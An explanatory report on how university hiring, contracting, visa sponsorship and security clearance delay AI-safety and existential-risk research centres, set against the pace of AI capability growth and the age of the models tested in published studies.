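# Slow university hiring, contracting and review in a fast-moving field: how AI and existential-risk research centres are delayed and what can be done

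## University research centres and the pace of AI

A research centre is a group inside a university that studies one subject, usually funded by grants and gifts. Some centres study existential risk, meaning the risk of events that would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over advanced AI. Others study AI safety or AI policy. Centre staff need approval from other parts of the university to hire a colleague, sponsor a visa, buy computing, sign a contract or run a study on people. Getting approval can take months, and the AI systems that many centres study also change within months. Some researchers and funders conclude that universities are poorly suited to this work, and they point to the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that closed in 2024 after years of conflict with its faculty. However,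 the approval procedures protect job applicants, research participants and public money, and deans cannot waive the ones that are required by law.

### Why a centre with its own money still needs the university

Even a centre that raises millions may own nothing, because in most cases it has no legal existence apart from the university, which employs its staff, buys its equipment and enters into its contracts. The University System of Georgia's *Academic & Student Affairs Handbook* defines a centre as an organisational base for research in one area or in closely related ones, and describes it as "not an autonomous structure" within the university. Under Missouri State University's *University Center Policy*, even centres funded mainly by outside grants, contracts, fees and gifts must go through the university's procedures to start and to continue.

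A research centre depends most on its host department and the university's research office. The department employs the centre's staff, holds its money and signs its forms. The research office approves grant applications, negotiates research contracts and checks that projects follow the rules. At Kent State University, no one may hold a primary faculty appointment in a centre, so a professor who works in one must belong to a department. Under the University of Oregon's *Guidance for University Research and Innovation Institutes*, research centres rely mainly on other units for administration and have less financial independence than the university's institutes. The University of Montana makes a similar distinction. Its institutes typically have their own administrative staff, while a centre may last only as long as a particular project or funding commitment. Arrangements vary between universities,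 and a big centre may employ its own finance or personnel officer, but that officer can rarely make legally binding commitments for the university.

This dependence is clearest in the rules on who may sign agreements. The University of Exeter requires every agreement to be in the university's name, approved by the contracts team and signed by an authorised officer, even when the other party has addressed the letter to the researcher personally. At the University of Southampton, only the research and innovation office may sign confidentiality agreements, which an AI company may well want before it shows an academic an unreleased model.

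Publication is less restricted, and an academic can normally post a paper without asking anyone. The university is involved earlier, when the research office negotiates a sponsor's right to read or delay a paper, and when the ethics board (the committee that reviews research on people) approves a study that a journal would refuse without that approval.

### One grant, from award to first day

Suppose that a foundation votes to pay for a two-year study of whether a new AI model can talk people into false beliefs. The centre needs one new researcher, a contract for computing and several hundred volunteers. The money now enters an approval chain, a sequence of people or committees who must each agree before something can happen. The order varies and some steps can run side by side, but a typical chain has these links:

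1. The research office compares the award letter with the application and negotiates any terms that the university will not accept, for instance on ownership of the results.
2. Other offices read the contract where it touches their work. The University of Manchester names human resources, estates, procurement, legal, finance, research governance and IT as examples of teams that may have to review a contract before signature.
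3. An authorised officer signs. In Edge Hill University's *Individuals authorised to sign agreements on behalf of the University* (2019), the director of the research office signs for research councils and other major funders, and a dean signs for other research. Under the University of Wolverhampton's *Contract Signing Policy and Procedure*, nobody may sign before the legal services office has completed an authorisation form. At the University of Cambridge, a contract that affects more than one department needs someone from a short list of senior officers.
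4. The finance office opens an account for the grant, so that the centre has something to charge costs to.
5. The head of the host department and the personnel office approve the post, its grade, its salary and the advertisement. A panel chooses a candidate, and the personnel office approves the offer.
6. If the candidate comes from abroad, the university agrees to sponsor a visa and the government decides whether to grant it. Work in some technical subjects also needs a security clearance.
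7. The purchasing office approves the computing contract. Above the purchasing threshold, a price that law or university policy sets, it must first collect quotes or run a competition.
8. The ethics board approves the study itself.

Until the fifth and sixth approvals are in place, the researcher can do little except read and plan, so the research may begin well after the person's start date. The centre's director, who raised the money, usually has a direct say in only one of these decisions, the choice of candidate.

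### Elapsed time and working time

Elapsed time is calendar time from request to result, including waiting. Working time is the hours people spend on the task. If a contract waits in a queue for five weeks and a lawyer then reads it in two hours, the elapsed time is five weeks and the working time is two hours. People who complain about university bureaucracy often confuse the two. A survey in which academics estimate the share of their week they spend on administration measures working time, so it cannot show how long a contract or an appointment took.

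In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) found that journals took a median of 137 days from receiving a manuscript to publishing it online, in a set of papers evaluating AI language models. The same article cites a survey in which researchers reported spending a median of 14 hours formatting each manuscript. Formatting is only part of the work, so these figures don't measure the total wait. Dropping journals' formatting rules would save authors nearly two working days per paper, but might hardly speed up publication.

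Reducing staff workload and shortening delays require different remedies. A shorter form saves working time, but the project starts no earlier if the form then waits for a committee that meets once a month. Having two offices review a contract at the same time shortens the wait, although the staff do the same amount of work. Delays do more harm than extra work to a centre whose field is changing quickly, though a centre of five people who do their own paperwork will feel both.

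### How fast AI is changing

The most widely used measure of the pace of AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, gives AI models the same tasks, and estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

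A doubling time turns any delay into a multiplier. If a project starts d months late and the trend holds in the meantime, the time horizon of the best models will have grown by a factor of

2^(d / 3.6)

Six months contain 1.67 doublings, which multiply the time horizon by about 3. Nine months contain 2.5 doublings and multiply it by 5.7, and twelve months multiply it by 10. A team that planned its tests around a model with a two-hour horizon and then waited nine months for approvals would start work when models had a horizon of more than eleven hours.

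The answer depends heavily on the doubling time used in the formula. In January, METR (2026) estimated it at about 131 days for models released since 2023 and about 197 days over the whole period it had measured.

| Delay | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 131 days | Every 197 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 9 months | 5.7 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| 12 months | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 |

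The doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A 10% change in either direction would put the nine-month multiplier between 4.8 and 6.9. The horizons of individual models are less certain, since counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. METR may also have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, and this unresolved possible bias could change the doubling time too.

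A multiplier of 5.7 is harder to interpret, because it describes task length, and a model with ten times the horizon is not ten times as able. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks which take people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

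METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks with solutions a computer can check. Progress is weaker on tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A good deal of the work at existential-risk centres requires this kind of judgement.

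Above all, the formula does not show how fast research findings go out of date. A weakness found in one model may last through several doublings, or the model's developer may fix it the following week.

### How old the tested models are when studies appear

The age of the models academics test, measured on the day of publication, shows the effect of delay on research more directly. Gabashvili calculated it for 1,845 publications from January 2023 to November 2026, using the newest model each one tested. The median age was 474 days, or 15.6 months. It rose from 246 days in 2023 to 557 in 2025, then fell slightly to 531 in 2026. The share of papers published after a successor model's release kept rising, from 69% in 2023 to 97% in 2026. The gap had stopped growing by 2026, but developers were releasing more models within it.

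Most of that sample comes from medicine, which *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examines on a larger scale. A lag could be computed for about half of the study's 11,628 records from the PubMed database, and the mean grew from roughly 4 months at the start of 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026. The median age of the models tested was 21 months in randomised trials, the most rigorous design, and 3 months in preprints, which authors post online before peer review.

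The AI models tested in journal articles age mostly before submission rather than during peer review, which some researchers give as a reason for leaving academia. In the 545 journal articles for which Gabashvili had usable submission dates, the newest model was already a median of 299 days old at submission, compared with the 137 days between submission and publication. Of the articles published after a successor to their model was released, 81% were also submitted after that release. Preprints tested models about 109 days younger than those in newly submitted journal manuscripts, although the difference was not statistically significant in a statistical model with more controls.

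University approvals would cause delays in the months before submission, and Gabashvili lists institutional approval among the possible causes, along with late adoption of new models, coordination between co-authors, writing, and earlier rejections. The dates cannot show which of these was responsible. Papers that relied on human assessors, who had to be recruited, did not test significantly older models than papers with automated scoring, which is indirect evidence against procedure as the cause. However, only 60 papers relied on human assessors, and the method of assessment was unknown for most of the sample.

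Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the age of the models in trials to the researchers' choice of model, not to the length of trials. Their evidence is that 62% of randomised trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints, and that among studies of families still in development, the models in trials were no more out of date than those in other studies. The inference is weaker than it looks, because the second comparison rests on 22 trials, and because a trial that began with a current model and took two years could easily end with a discontinued one. A delay would then look like a poor choice of model in the data.

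Still, researchers' choice of model clearly plays a part. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models in published evaluations with the best model available at the time of testing, which in principle excludes publication delay. Gringras and Salahshoor identified 18,574 evaluation papers in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, and could score the models in 12,668 of them on a general index of AI capability. The median paper's model trailed the best one by 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was widening by about 4 points a year. For most papers they had to estimate the date of testing, and an estimate that is too late makes the gap look too wide. In the 746 scored papers that stated a date, the median gap was 3.52 points. Some academics therefore test old or cheap models when better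 ones are available, and no reform of hiring or purchasing would by itself change that.

These studies show that published evaluations usually describe superseded systems. They don't measure how much of the lag faster university administration would remove, because none of the datasets records when a contract was signed, a post was filled or an ethics application was approved.

### Which questions expire

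Some findings about AI go out of date faster than others. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) audited 40 hand-picked studies, in which the newest model had a median age of 281 days, and proposed sorting claims by how quickly they date. Claims about what AI can currently do, and rankings of models, may no longer hold after a single major release. Findings about how a product behaves, such as which requests it refuses, may also become outdated, since a company can change that behaviour without releasing a new model. Patterns of error may persist even as scores improve. Findings about people and institutions, such as whether students trust an AI tutor, often last longer. The scheme is untested, but it fits the work of an existential-risk centre quite well.

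Evaluations of particular models and tests of their safeguards go out of date quickly. Advice on current policy also loses value quickly, but because of political deadlines, since a submission on a draft law is worth little after the vote. Research that stays useful for longer includes theoretical work on how an AI system's goals could diverge from its designers' intentions, ethical questions such as what the present generation owes to later ones, and long-run strategy. A nine-month wait for a philosopher's contract does not make the philosophy out of date, but the philosopher may take another job in the meantime, and if the grant has a fixed end date, the centre loses nine months of paid work.

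Many projects include work that stays useful after the model they tested is superseded. One model's score on a persuasion test dates quickly, but the test can be used again on the next model. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that the model can be replaced, or setting a rule that the trial will use the newest one available at registration. Wording also affects how long a finding holds. In Iacono's example, a score of 68% for one model in one month remains true of that model, but becomes doubtful once an author writes that "large language models" score 68%. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of abstracts draw their conclusions about AI in general, and that only 18.4% of the full texts they could read give the date of the test.

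## Hiring a researcher

Universities' own timetables suggest that a centre will wait three to six months between asking to hire someone and that person's first day, and longer if the candidate needs a visa. Interviews take only a few days of this. The rest is spent approving the post, keeping the advertisement open, checking the chosen candidate and waiting for them to leave their current job. Most of the published figures come from planning guides for managers, so they describe a search in which nothing goes wrong.

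### Before the advertisement

The host department must first show that it has the money. The University of Oxford's *Planning a recruitment* requires a department to have funding at the right grade for the whole contract before it appoints anyone. A centre with eighteen months of grant money can therefore offer a contract of at most eighteen months, even if its director is confident of raising more. The University of Maryland, Baltimore's *Recruitment and Hiring Process* allows one to two weeks to confirm the budget, the number of posts and the type of contract.

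The manager then writes a job description, and the personnel office grades it by scoring the duties to place the job on the university's pay scale. The University of Oxford's *PDRA Recruitment Timeline*, a mathematics department guide to hiring postdoctoral researchers, allows 10 working days for grading on top of three to five for authorising the vacancy. In Baltimore the pay office takes three to five working days if the post has an existing job description, and 10 to 30 if it has to create a new job. The personnel team for the University of Washington's executive offices asks for six weeks' notice before it posts a new or altered job, and four weeks for an unchanged replacement. A centre hiring its first research engineer, who builds the software for AI experiments, will usually face the longer wait.

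Several people may then have to approve the vacancy in turn. Bangor University's *Recruitment & Selection Timeline* allows three to five working days for the university's executive, another three to five for personnel and finance, and five to ten for preparing the advertisement. Imperial College London's *Recruitment Hub* aims to send a new request to approvers within five working days and to post the job within two days of the last approval. Neither target includes the time approvers take.

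### From the advertisement to the first day

Oxford's mathematicians recommend advertising for three to four weeks. The University of Bristol's *Timescales and costs* suggests two to three weeks, or at least 28 days if the job might go to someone from overseas who needs a work visa. The 28-day minimum seems to be left over from older immigration rules, since Oxford tells its departments that the strict rules on advertising periods no longer apply.

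After the closing date, the panel needs about a week to agree a shortlist. Bristol gives candidates a week's notice of the interview, while the University of Glasgow asks for 10 to 14 days. Finding a date when the panel members are all free can add to the wait. Once the panel has chosen someone, the university takes up references and may run a background check. In Baltimore the check takes five to seven working days, or longer if the candidate studied abroad.

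The offer needs approval too. Under Imperial College London's *Recruitment Timeline* (2023), the manager agrees terms with the candidate verbally, finance and the department approve them, and the candidate then gets a conditional contract that becomes unconditional after the checks. Oxford's mathematics department allows one or two weeks for the candidate to accept, and up to a month if the first choices refuse. Candidates who already have a job must then work a notice period, which Bristol expects to last one to three months.

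The Oxford steps add up to about 9 to 11 weeks without grading and 11 to 13 with it. Imperial estimates 14 weeks from request to signed contract, plus extra time for grading, and the University of Reading warns managers of researchers that the process can take up to three months. The Oxford and Imperial totals do not include the notice period.

### A worked example

Suppose a centre in Baltimore wants to hire a research engineer. The table below shows the university's own figures, in working days, on the assumption that each step starts only after the previous one ends. Where the university gives a limit, such as two weeks for first interviews, the table uses the full limit.

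| Step | Existing job description | New job description |
|---|---|---|
| Meet personnel staff, gather job details, confirm budget | 25–30 | 25–30 |
| Departmental approval | 2–5 | 2–5 |
| Pay office review | 3–5 | 10–30 |
| Finalise and post the advertisement | 2–5 | 2–5 |
| Advertisement open | 10 | 10 |
| Screen applications | 4–7 | 4–7 |
| Arrange and hold first interviews | 11–13 | 11–13 |
| Second interviews | 5 | 5 |
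| References | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| Background check | 6–9 | 6–9 |
| Offer, letter and signature | 6–9 | 6–9 |
| **Total** | **75–101** | **82–126** |

The process takes 15 to 20 weeks with an existing job description and 16 to 25 weeks with a new one. At METR's latest rate, the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, roughly triples in 25 weeks.

Some of these steps can overlap. The three planning tasks in the first row can be done at the same time, in two weeks, which saves 15 to 20 days. The personnel office releases applications in batches while the advertisement is open, so a manager who reads them as they arrive saves another three to five days. Taking up references during the background check saves one to three more. With all three overlaps, the totals fall to 56–73 days and 63–98 days, or roughly 11 to 15 weeks and 13 to 20 weeks. The pay office review can't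 overlap with the advertisement, because the university will not post a job that it hasn't graded, but the panel can use that time to set its interview dates.

Baltimore also publishes an example with dates. Preparation began on 27 October 2023 and took two weeks. The start date was the end of February 2024, four months after preparation began. The advertisement stayed open for six weeks over Christmas instead of the usual two.

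Few universities publish measured hiring times, and those that do measure different things. *Average Time to Hire*, from the University of California's agriculture and natural resources division, gives 120 days or more for career posts. UC Davis' *Making Progress on Work that Matters* reports 9.4 days to review whether a post should be filled, and 42.4 days from the pay office's approval to the candidate's acceptance. The Davis figures leave out the notice period and the time spent writing the job description, so they can't be compared directly with the division's figure.

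### Hiring times outside universities

Hardly any independent AI safety organisations publish figures on how quickly they hire, though they are widely assumed to be faster than universities. Apollo Research's *We're hiring* gives the clearest figure. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, aims for successful candidates to start within three months of applying. In the Baltimore example, someone who applied on the first day would have waited about three and a half months to start, and someone who applied on the last day about two. On this evidence, Apollo is not obviously quicker once applications are in. It may be much quicker at deciding to advertise, but it gives no figure for how long that takes.

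Other organisations describe their tests but not how long the whole hiring process takes. METR's *Careers* mentions a work trial of about two days, and FAR.AI's *Research Engineer* lists a 72-minute programming test, two interviews and a paid trial of up to a week. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and its *Careers* also lists stages but no total time.

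AISI is still the most useful comparison, because as part of the civil service it began with rules at least as strict as a university's. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how AISI was exempted from some of them. AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying, and in 2024 AISI asked the Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, to help it compete for them. The Commission can legally exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the service justify it. It let AISI make a small number of appointments this way, within agreed limits on the type of role and the method of selection. In return, AISI ran several technical and behavioural interviews for each candidate and reported on its use of the exemption. The Commission publishes the more senior exceptions. It later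 raised AISI's allowance and offered the same arrangement to other bodies, but it has not published how long AISI's appointments took.

### What the rules protect

Grading a job before anyone applies ties the salary to the duties, which makes it harder for a university to pay one person more than another for equal work because they negotiated better. At UC ANR the personnel office reviews each job's classification and pay for consistency across the state. Advertising the job gives people the director doesn't know a chance to apply, and a panel makes it harder for the director to appoint a friend.

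Favouritism is a risk in a field this small. In one hiring round, the Effective Altruism Foundation, a charity from the movement that funds much existential-risk research, found most of its promising candidates through its own networks and the wider movement. A centre that recruits in the same way could fill every post with friends of friends, many of whom might be excellent, without ever finding out who else was available.

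Oxford involves more than one person at every stage of hiring, requires the panel's chair to have had training within the past four years, and wants at least one man and one woman on each panel. It also tells departments that, before advertising a post, they should consider existing staff whose contracts are ending. This step can delay a centre's search, but it protects the centre's own researchers, who are often on fixed-term contracts.

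Oxford warns that "bias can occur if recruitments are hurried" and advises panels to leave a decision until the next day if necessary. This is a good argument for giving panels enough time to think, and waiting overnight delays the hire by only a day. It does not justify leaving a job description ungraded in a queue for three weeks. In the Baltimore example, most of the delay comes before the panel meets any candidates.

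### Pay scales

A pay scale can protect fairness, but it can also lengthen a search. If the first choice turns down the salary, the manager may need another approval to offer more. Otherwise, the panel must go to its second choice or start again.

The gap in pay for technical staff is large. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a two-year engineering post in June 2026 at £45,505 to £51,465. AISI offered £85,000 to £135,000 for a research engineer in an undated advertisement, so its lowest salary was 65% above the Turing's highest. The Turing is not a university and the two jobs may differ in seniority, but a university centre competes for some of the same people. FAR.AI offers $100,000 to $190,000, and METR says its base salaries are competitive with those at the top AI companies.

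AISI reaches its figures by adding a "technical talent allowance" to a civil service salary. A university could do something similar with a market supplement, though this would somewhat weaken the pay equity that grading exists to protect. The annual pay round won't close the gap, because a slightly larger rise makes little difference to an engineer who could earn £30,000 more elsewhere. Times Higher Education's *Higher pay rises agreed at universities outside national award* (2026) reported that some universities outside the UK's national pay negotiations had agreed larger increases, while the national award faced postponement.

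### Hiring freezes since 2025

In early 2025 many American universities stopped hiring because they feared losing federal money. Michigan Public (2025) listed MIT, Cornell, Northwestern and Stanford among them. Harvard paused staff and faculty hiring that March. It extended the pause in July as it prepared to lose up to $1 billion a year (*Harvard’s Hiring Freeze Continues*, Harvard Magazine, 2025).

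A centre with its own grants can often get an exemption. The Stanford Daily's *University freezes staff hiring* (2025) reported that posts fully funded from sources such as research awards could go ahead if the dean's office confirmed them. Harvard University's *Financial Stewardship* named positions essential to gift- or grant-funded projects as possible exceptions. But someone has to apply for the exemption and someone has to grant it. At Rutgers, which froze hiring on 9 July 2026, a successful request only allows the post to enter the normal approval process, under Rutgers University's *Hiring Freeze and Position Cost Control Measures Guidelines* (2026). The freeze therefore adds a step even for posts that it doesn't block. (The hiring freeze at the Future of Humanity Institute was different, since its own faculty imposed it on that one centre.)

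Cuts may also slow the offices that handle appointments. *Colleges made deep staff cuts while adding tenure-track faculty last year* (Unglesbee, 2026) reports that American colleges had 6.6% fewer full-time staff and 23.9% fewer part-time staff in 2025, while the number of tenure-track faculty rose by 7%. Those totals don't show how many of the lost staff worked in personnel or research administration. But fewer searches can free up the remaining recruiters. At UC Davis, where recruitment has slowed, the time from pay approval to acceptance fell from 48.2 days in September 2025 to 42.4.

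In the UK, 79% of universities that answered a Universities UK survey had frozen or paused hiring at some point in the previous three years, according to Times Higher Education's *Two in five universities considering mergers as majority cut jobs* (2026). Only 48 universities replied, or 34% of Universities UK's members according to Advance HE's *Governance News Alert*, so the true share could be quite different. Times Higher Education's *New wave of redundancy schemes announced pre-Christmas* (2026) names Middlesex, Bournemouth and Bangor among the latest universities with savings plans.

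Redundancies slow any hiring that continues, because universities try to find other jobs for staff they are about to lose. Bangor warns managers to allow extra time if it has to consider such candidates for a vacancy. Glasgow does not release shortlisting paperwork until it has reviewed these candidates. A centre with a full grant may therefore have to wait longer to hire because an unrelated department is closing.

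### Quicker forms of appointment

**Standing job descriptions.** Oxford keeps generic job descriptions for many roles, and a department that uses one doesn't have to write a new description or have it graded. In the Baltimore figures, using an existing description saves 7 to 25 working days, and at Washington, replacing someone without changing the job saves two weeks. A centre could have a research engineer's job graded before it has the money to hire one. That work may prove unnecessary, and the description may not fit. For example, if the centre later wants someone to lead a team, it will have to go back to the pay office.

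**Temporary appointments.** UC ANR makes accelerated limited-term hires in 14 to 30 days, compared with 120 or more for career posts. The UNC-Chapel Hill psychology department's *Process for Posting and Hiring Temporary Staff and Post Doc Position* gives three to five weeks for a temporary employee or postdoctoral researcher. The job is advertised for three days, and the slowest step, the background check, takes seven to ten days. A three-day advertisement mostly reaches people who already know about the job. People with secure jobs or families may also refuse a short contract, and a centre that wants to keep a temporary hire may have to run a full search later.

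**Direct hire.** A department can sometimes appoint a named person without a competition. Reading requires an advertisement for research posts of a year or more unless the grant or fellowship application names the researcher, and Oxford may waive the advertisement if the grant names someone. Naming the engineer in the application could remove the advertisement, shortlist and interviews, which take at least five weeks on the Oxford mathematics timetable. But the centre must find that person before it applies, and they must still be free when the funder decides. Direct hire also removes the main protection against favouritism, and it is not always quick. Washington's executive offices ask for six weeks before a temporary employee can start, even when the manager has already chosen someone.

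**Pooled recruitment.** One search can fill several posts or leave a list of good candidates for the next vacancy. UC Davis used a single recruitment strategy for three posts in its disability centre and received applications faster. An AI centre could search for research engineers jointly with a computer science department. Both partners must have funding at the same time and agree on one job description, and strong candidates on a reserve list will not wait long. Building on AISI's arrangement, a university could go further by approving a set number of similar posts in advance and checking afterwards how the centre filled them.

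Some centres avoid the university's process altogether by having an outside charity employ the researcher.

### What Iowa State changed

Some universities have shortened the ordinary process instead. Iowa State University's *Recruiter support making staff job searches better and shorter* reports that the average time to fill a professional or scientific staff post fell from 112 days to 63 in the year to June 2020. The university had cut the minimum advertising period from 15 or 30 days to seven, and most vacancies now used the minimum. It had also set up a central team of five recruitment specialists and a coordinator. The team first met the hiring manager to learn what the job involved, then screened eligible applicants by telephone as they applied, rather than waiting for the closing date. Small interview panels replaced many of the larger search committees.

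Earlier screening seems to have mattered more than the short advertisement. The time spent on screening, interviews and assessment fell from 88 days to 54, which accounts for 34 of the 49 days saved. The other 15 are about what a shorter advertisement would save. The time to fill posts under the state's merit system, which must stay open for at least ten days, also fell, from 72 days to 60. This before-and-after comparison has no control group, and the second period includes the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have reduced the number of searches. The data cover professional staff, so they apply better to a research engineer than to a professor.

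University College London (UCL) made a similar change for applicants. *Recruitment isn't an endurance test* (Goff, 2026) reports that UCL cut the time needed to apply for many roles from over an hour to about four minutes, and that time to hire fell by 44%. Applicant numbers rose by 450%, and UCL recruited significantly more senior women, disabled people and staff from diverse ethnic backgrounds. Goff, who directs recruitment at UCL, gives no starting figure for time to hire. UCL also made several changes together, so the article can't show which of them worked. Still, the results are evidence that a faster search need not be less fair. Panels would have more to read, since one that used to receive 40 applications would now receive 220.

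A centre can put the interview date in the advertisement and read applications as they arrive. Oxford already recommends both steps because good candidates have usually applied elsewhere too. Its good-practice timetable, which includes both steps, takes seven weeks from a live advertisement to a contract. A centre cannot create a recruitment team or rewrite the application form by itself.

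## Visas and security clearance for foreign researchers

A foreign candidate who accepts a job at a research centre still needs permission to work, and the university usually has to do part of the application. In the UK this might take about six weeks for an American, but it could take 15 weeks or more for an Indian or Chinese researcher working on AI, who also needs a security clearance. US universities face similar waits, and for much of the time between September 2025 and July 2026 they also faced a $100,000 fee for some hires from abroad.

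### What a sponsor takes on

Sponsoring a worker means vouching for that person to the government, and a UK university needs a licence to do it. The university confirms that the job is genuine and the salary high enough, then issues a certificate of sponsorship, an electronic record that the researcher cites in the visa application. Afterwards it must keep records and tell the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, if the researcher never arrives, stops coming to work or changes job. US universities have comparable duties, such as promising the Labor Department that they will pay a worker on an H-1B visa at least the local going rate.

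The Home Office can fine an employer up to £45,000 for each illegal worker on a first breach, and it can suspend or revoke its sponsor licence. Svoi UK's *How much does a Skilled Worker visa cost in 2026* reports that the Home Office warns sponsors "your licence may be revoked" for making a worker pay the Immigration Skills Charge, a levy on employers. In 2012 the government revoked London Metropolitan University's licence to sponsor foreign students, and more than 2,000 of them faced having to leave the country or find another university. An error over one postdoctoral researcher is very unlikely to lead to that, but the university's immigration office is responsible for everyone the university sponsors, so it has little reason to skip a check because one centre is in a hurry.

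### Skilled Worker and Global Talent visas

UK centres mostly use two visas. The Skilled Worker visa ties the researcher to a sponsor and a particular job, and requires a minimum salary. Since January 2026 new applicants have also needed a higher standard of English, level B2, according to the law firm Travers Smith. The Global Talent visa lets the researcher change employers without a new visa. Most applicants first need an endorsement from a body such as the Royal Society or UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder.

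The table compares the two visas for a researcher applying from abroad for a two-year stay. The Global Talent fees come from the Home Office (2026) list for 8 April, and the Skilled Worker fees from NHS Employers' *Increases to visa fees announced* (2026). The health surcharge is £1,035 a year, according to NHS Employers' *Skilled Worker Route*.

| | Skilled Worker | Global Talent |
|---|---|---|
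| Endorsement | None | £561 |
| Visa application | £819 | £205 |
| Certificate of sponsorship | £525 | None |
| Health surcharge, two years | £2,070 | £2,070 |
| **Total** | **£3,414** | **£2,836** |
| Security clearance for an AI research job | Depends on nationality | Not needed |

The government has since published a newer list, dated 8 October 2026, on UK Visas and Immigration's *UK visa fees* (2014), so applicants should check the amounts there. The university must pay for the certificate, and the researcher pays the other costs unless the university reimburses them. Research and teaching jobs are exempt from the skills charge, but a research engineer's job is not if it counts as software development. Over two years, the charge adds £960 at the lower rate for small employers and charities, or £2,640 at the full rate.

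### Which AI researchers need security clearance

The Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) is meant to stop foreign researchers from acquiring knowledge that could help build weapons of mass destruction or advanced conventional weapons. It does apply to AI. *Immigration Rules Appendix ATAS* names artificial intelligence, computer science and software engineering among the research subjects it covers. An applicant for a Skilled Worker visa needs a certificate if all of the following are true:

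- The applicant is not a national of one of 38 exempt countries, which include every EU member, the US, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea. China and India are not exempt.
- The employer also has a licence to sponsor students.
- The job has one of the listed occupation codes and involves research at PhD level or above.
- The research is in a listed subject.

The rule about student licences puts universities at a disadvantage because an AI company or an independent institute without such a licence can hire the same Indian researcher for the same project without waiting for clearance.

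Philosophy, law and politics are not listed subjects, but much of the research at existential-risk centres crosses disciplines. The University of Oxford's guidance *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)* tells departments to identify every subject code that fits a project and to apply for clearance if any of them requires it. A political scientist who also tests AI models may therefore need a certificate.

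The occupation codes cover researchers, lecturers and many kinds of engineer, but not software developers. A research engineer whose job is classified under the software developer code can therefore apply for the visa without a certificate. The engineer may still need one before starting research in a listed subject, because the rules can separately require it.

Clearance is free, but the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office (FCDO), which runs the scheme, takes at least 30 working days and offers no fast track. FCDO's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)* warns of longer waits between April and August, when more people apply. The University of York tells departments that a decision can take up to five months. Refusals are rare at Oxford, but the scheme may deter people who would fail from applying, and the refusal rate doesn't count them.

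A researcher also needs a new certificate if their job title or the content or scope of their project changes. This rule suits a chemist with a three-year experiment better than an AI researcher who may want to change topic after the next model comes out.

### A UK example

Suppose an Indian machine-learning researcher living in Bangalore accepts a job at a UK university. This example uses the FCDO's minimum time for security clearance and the Home Office's usual target of three weeks for a work visa from abroad. The number of weeks the university and the researcher take for their own steps is assumed.

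| Step | University | Researcher | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the research statement and choose subject codes | 2 | | |
| Fill in the clearance application | | 1 | |
| Decide on clearance | | | 6 |
| Check the clearance and issue the certificate of sponsorship | 1 | | |
| Apply for the visa and give fingerprints | | 1 | |
| Decide on the visa | | | 3 |
| Move to the UK | | 1 | |
| **Total** | **3** | **3** | **9** |

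The wait is 15 weeks, nine of them due to the government. If the clearance took York's five months, the total would be about 31 weeks. An American in the same job would skip the first three steps and could start in six weeks.

Paying for a priority visa decision, which costs £500 according to *UK Home Office Fees Increasing from 8 April 2026*, would save about two weeks. The centre could save two more weeks at no cost by writing the research statement while the job advertisement is still open. The FCDO accepts applications before the employment contract is final, once there is an offer and an agreed statement. The researcher would need neither clearance nor sponsorship with a Global Talent visa, so that route is faster in this example if preparing the application and getting the endorsement take less than ten weeks.

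The researcher's notice period may matter more than any of these time savings. If they resign as soon as they accept the offer, three months' notice runs alongside the paperwork and adds almost no delay. But people are reluctant to give up a job before they have a visa. If this researcher waits for the visa and then gives three months' notice, the centre will wait about 27 weeks.

### H-1B and J-1 visas

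The H-1B lets a US employer hire a foreign graduate for specialised work for three years, with a possible extension of three more. Congress limits new visas for most employers to a total of 65,000 a year, plus an allowance for people with advanced US degrees, so these employers must enter a lottery. Universities are exempt from the limit and can apply at any time of year. This gives a university centre an advantage over AI companies, though some nonprofit research organisations have the same exemption.

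For an H-1B, the university first gets the Labor Department to certify the wage and working conditions, which takes up to seven working days. It then sends a petition to US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides on it. Under the 2024 fee rule, a nonprofit employer pays $460 for the petition and a $500 fraud-prevention fee. Ordinary processing can take months, but for nearly $3,000 more, USCIS promises to act within 15 working days. A researcher who is abroad then applies for the visa itself at a US consulate.

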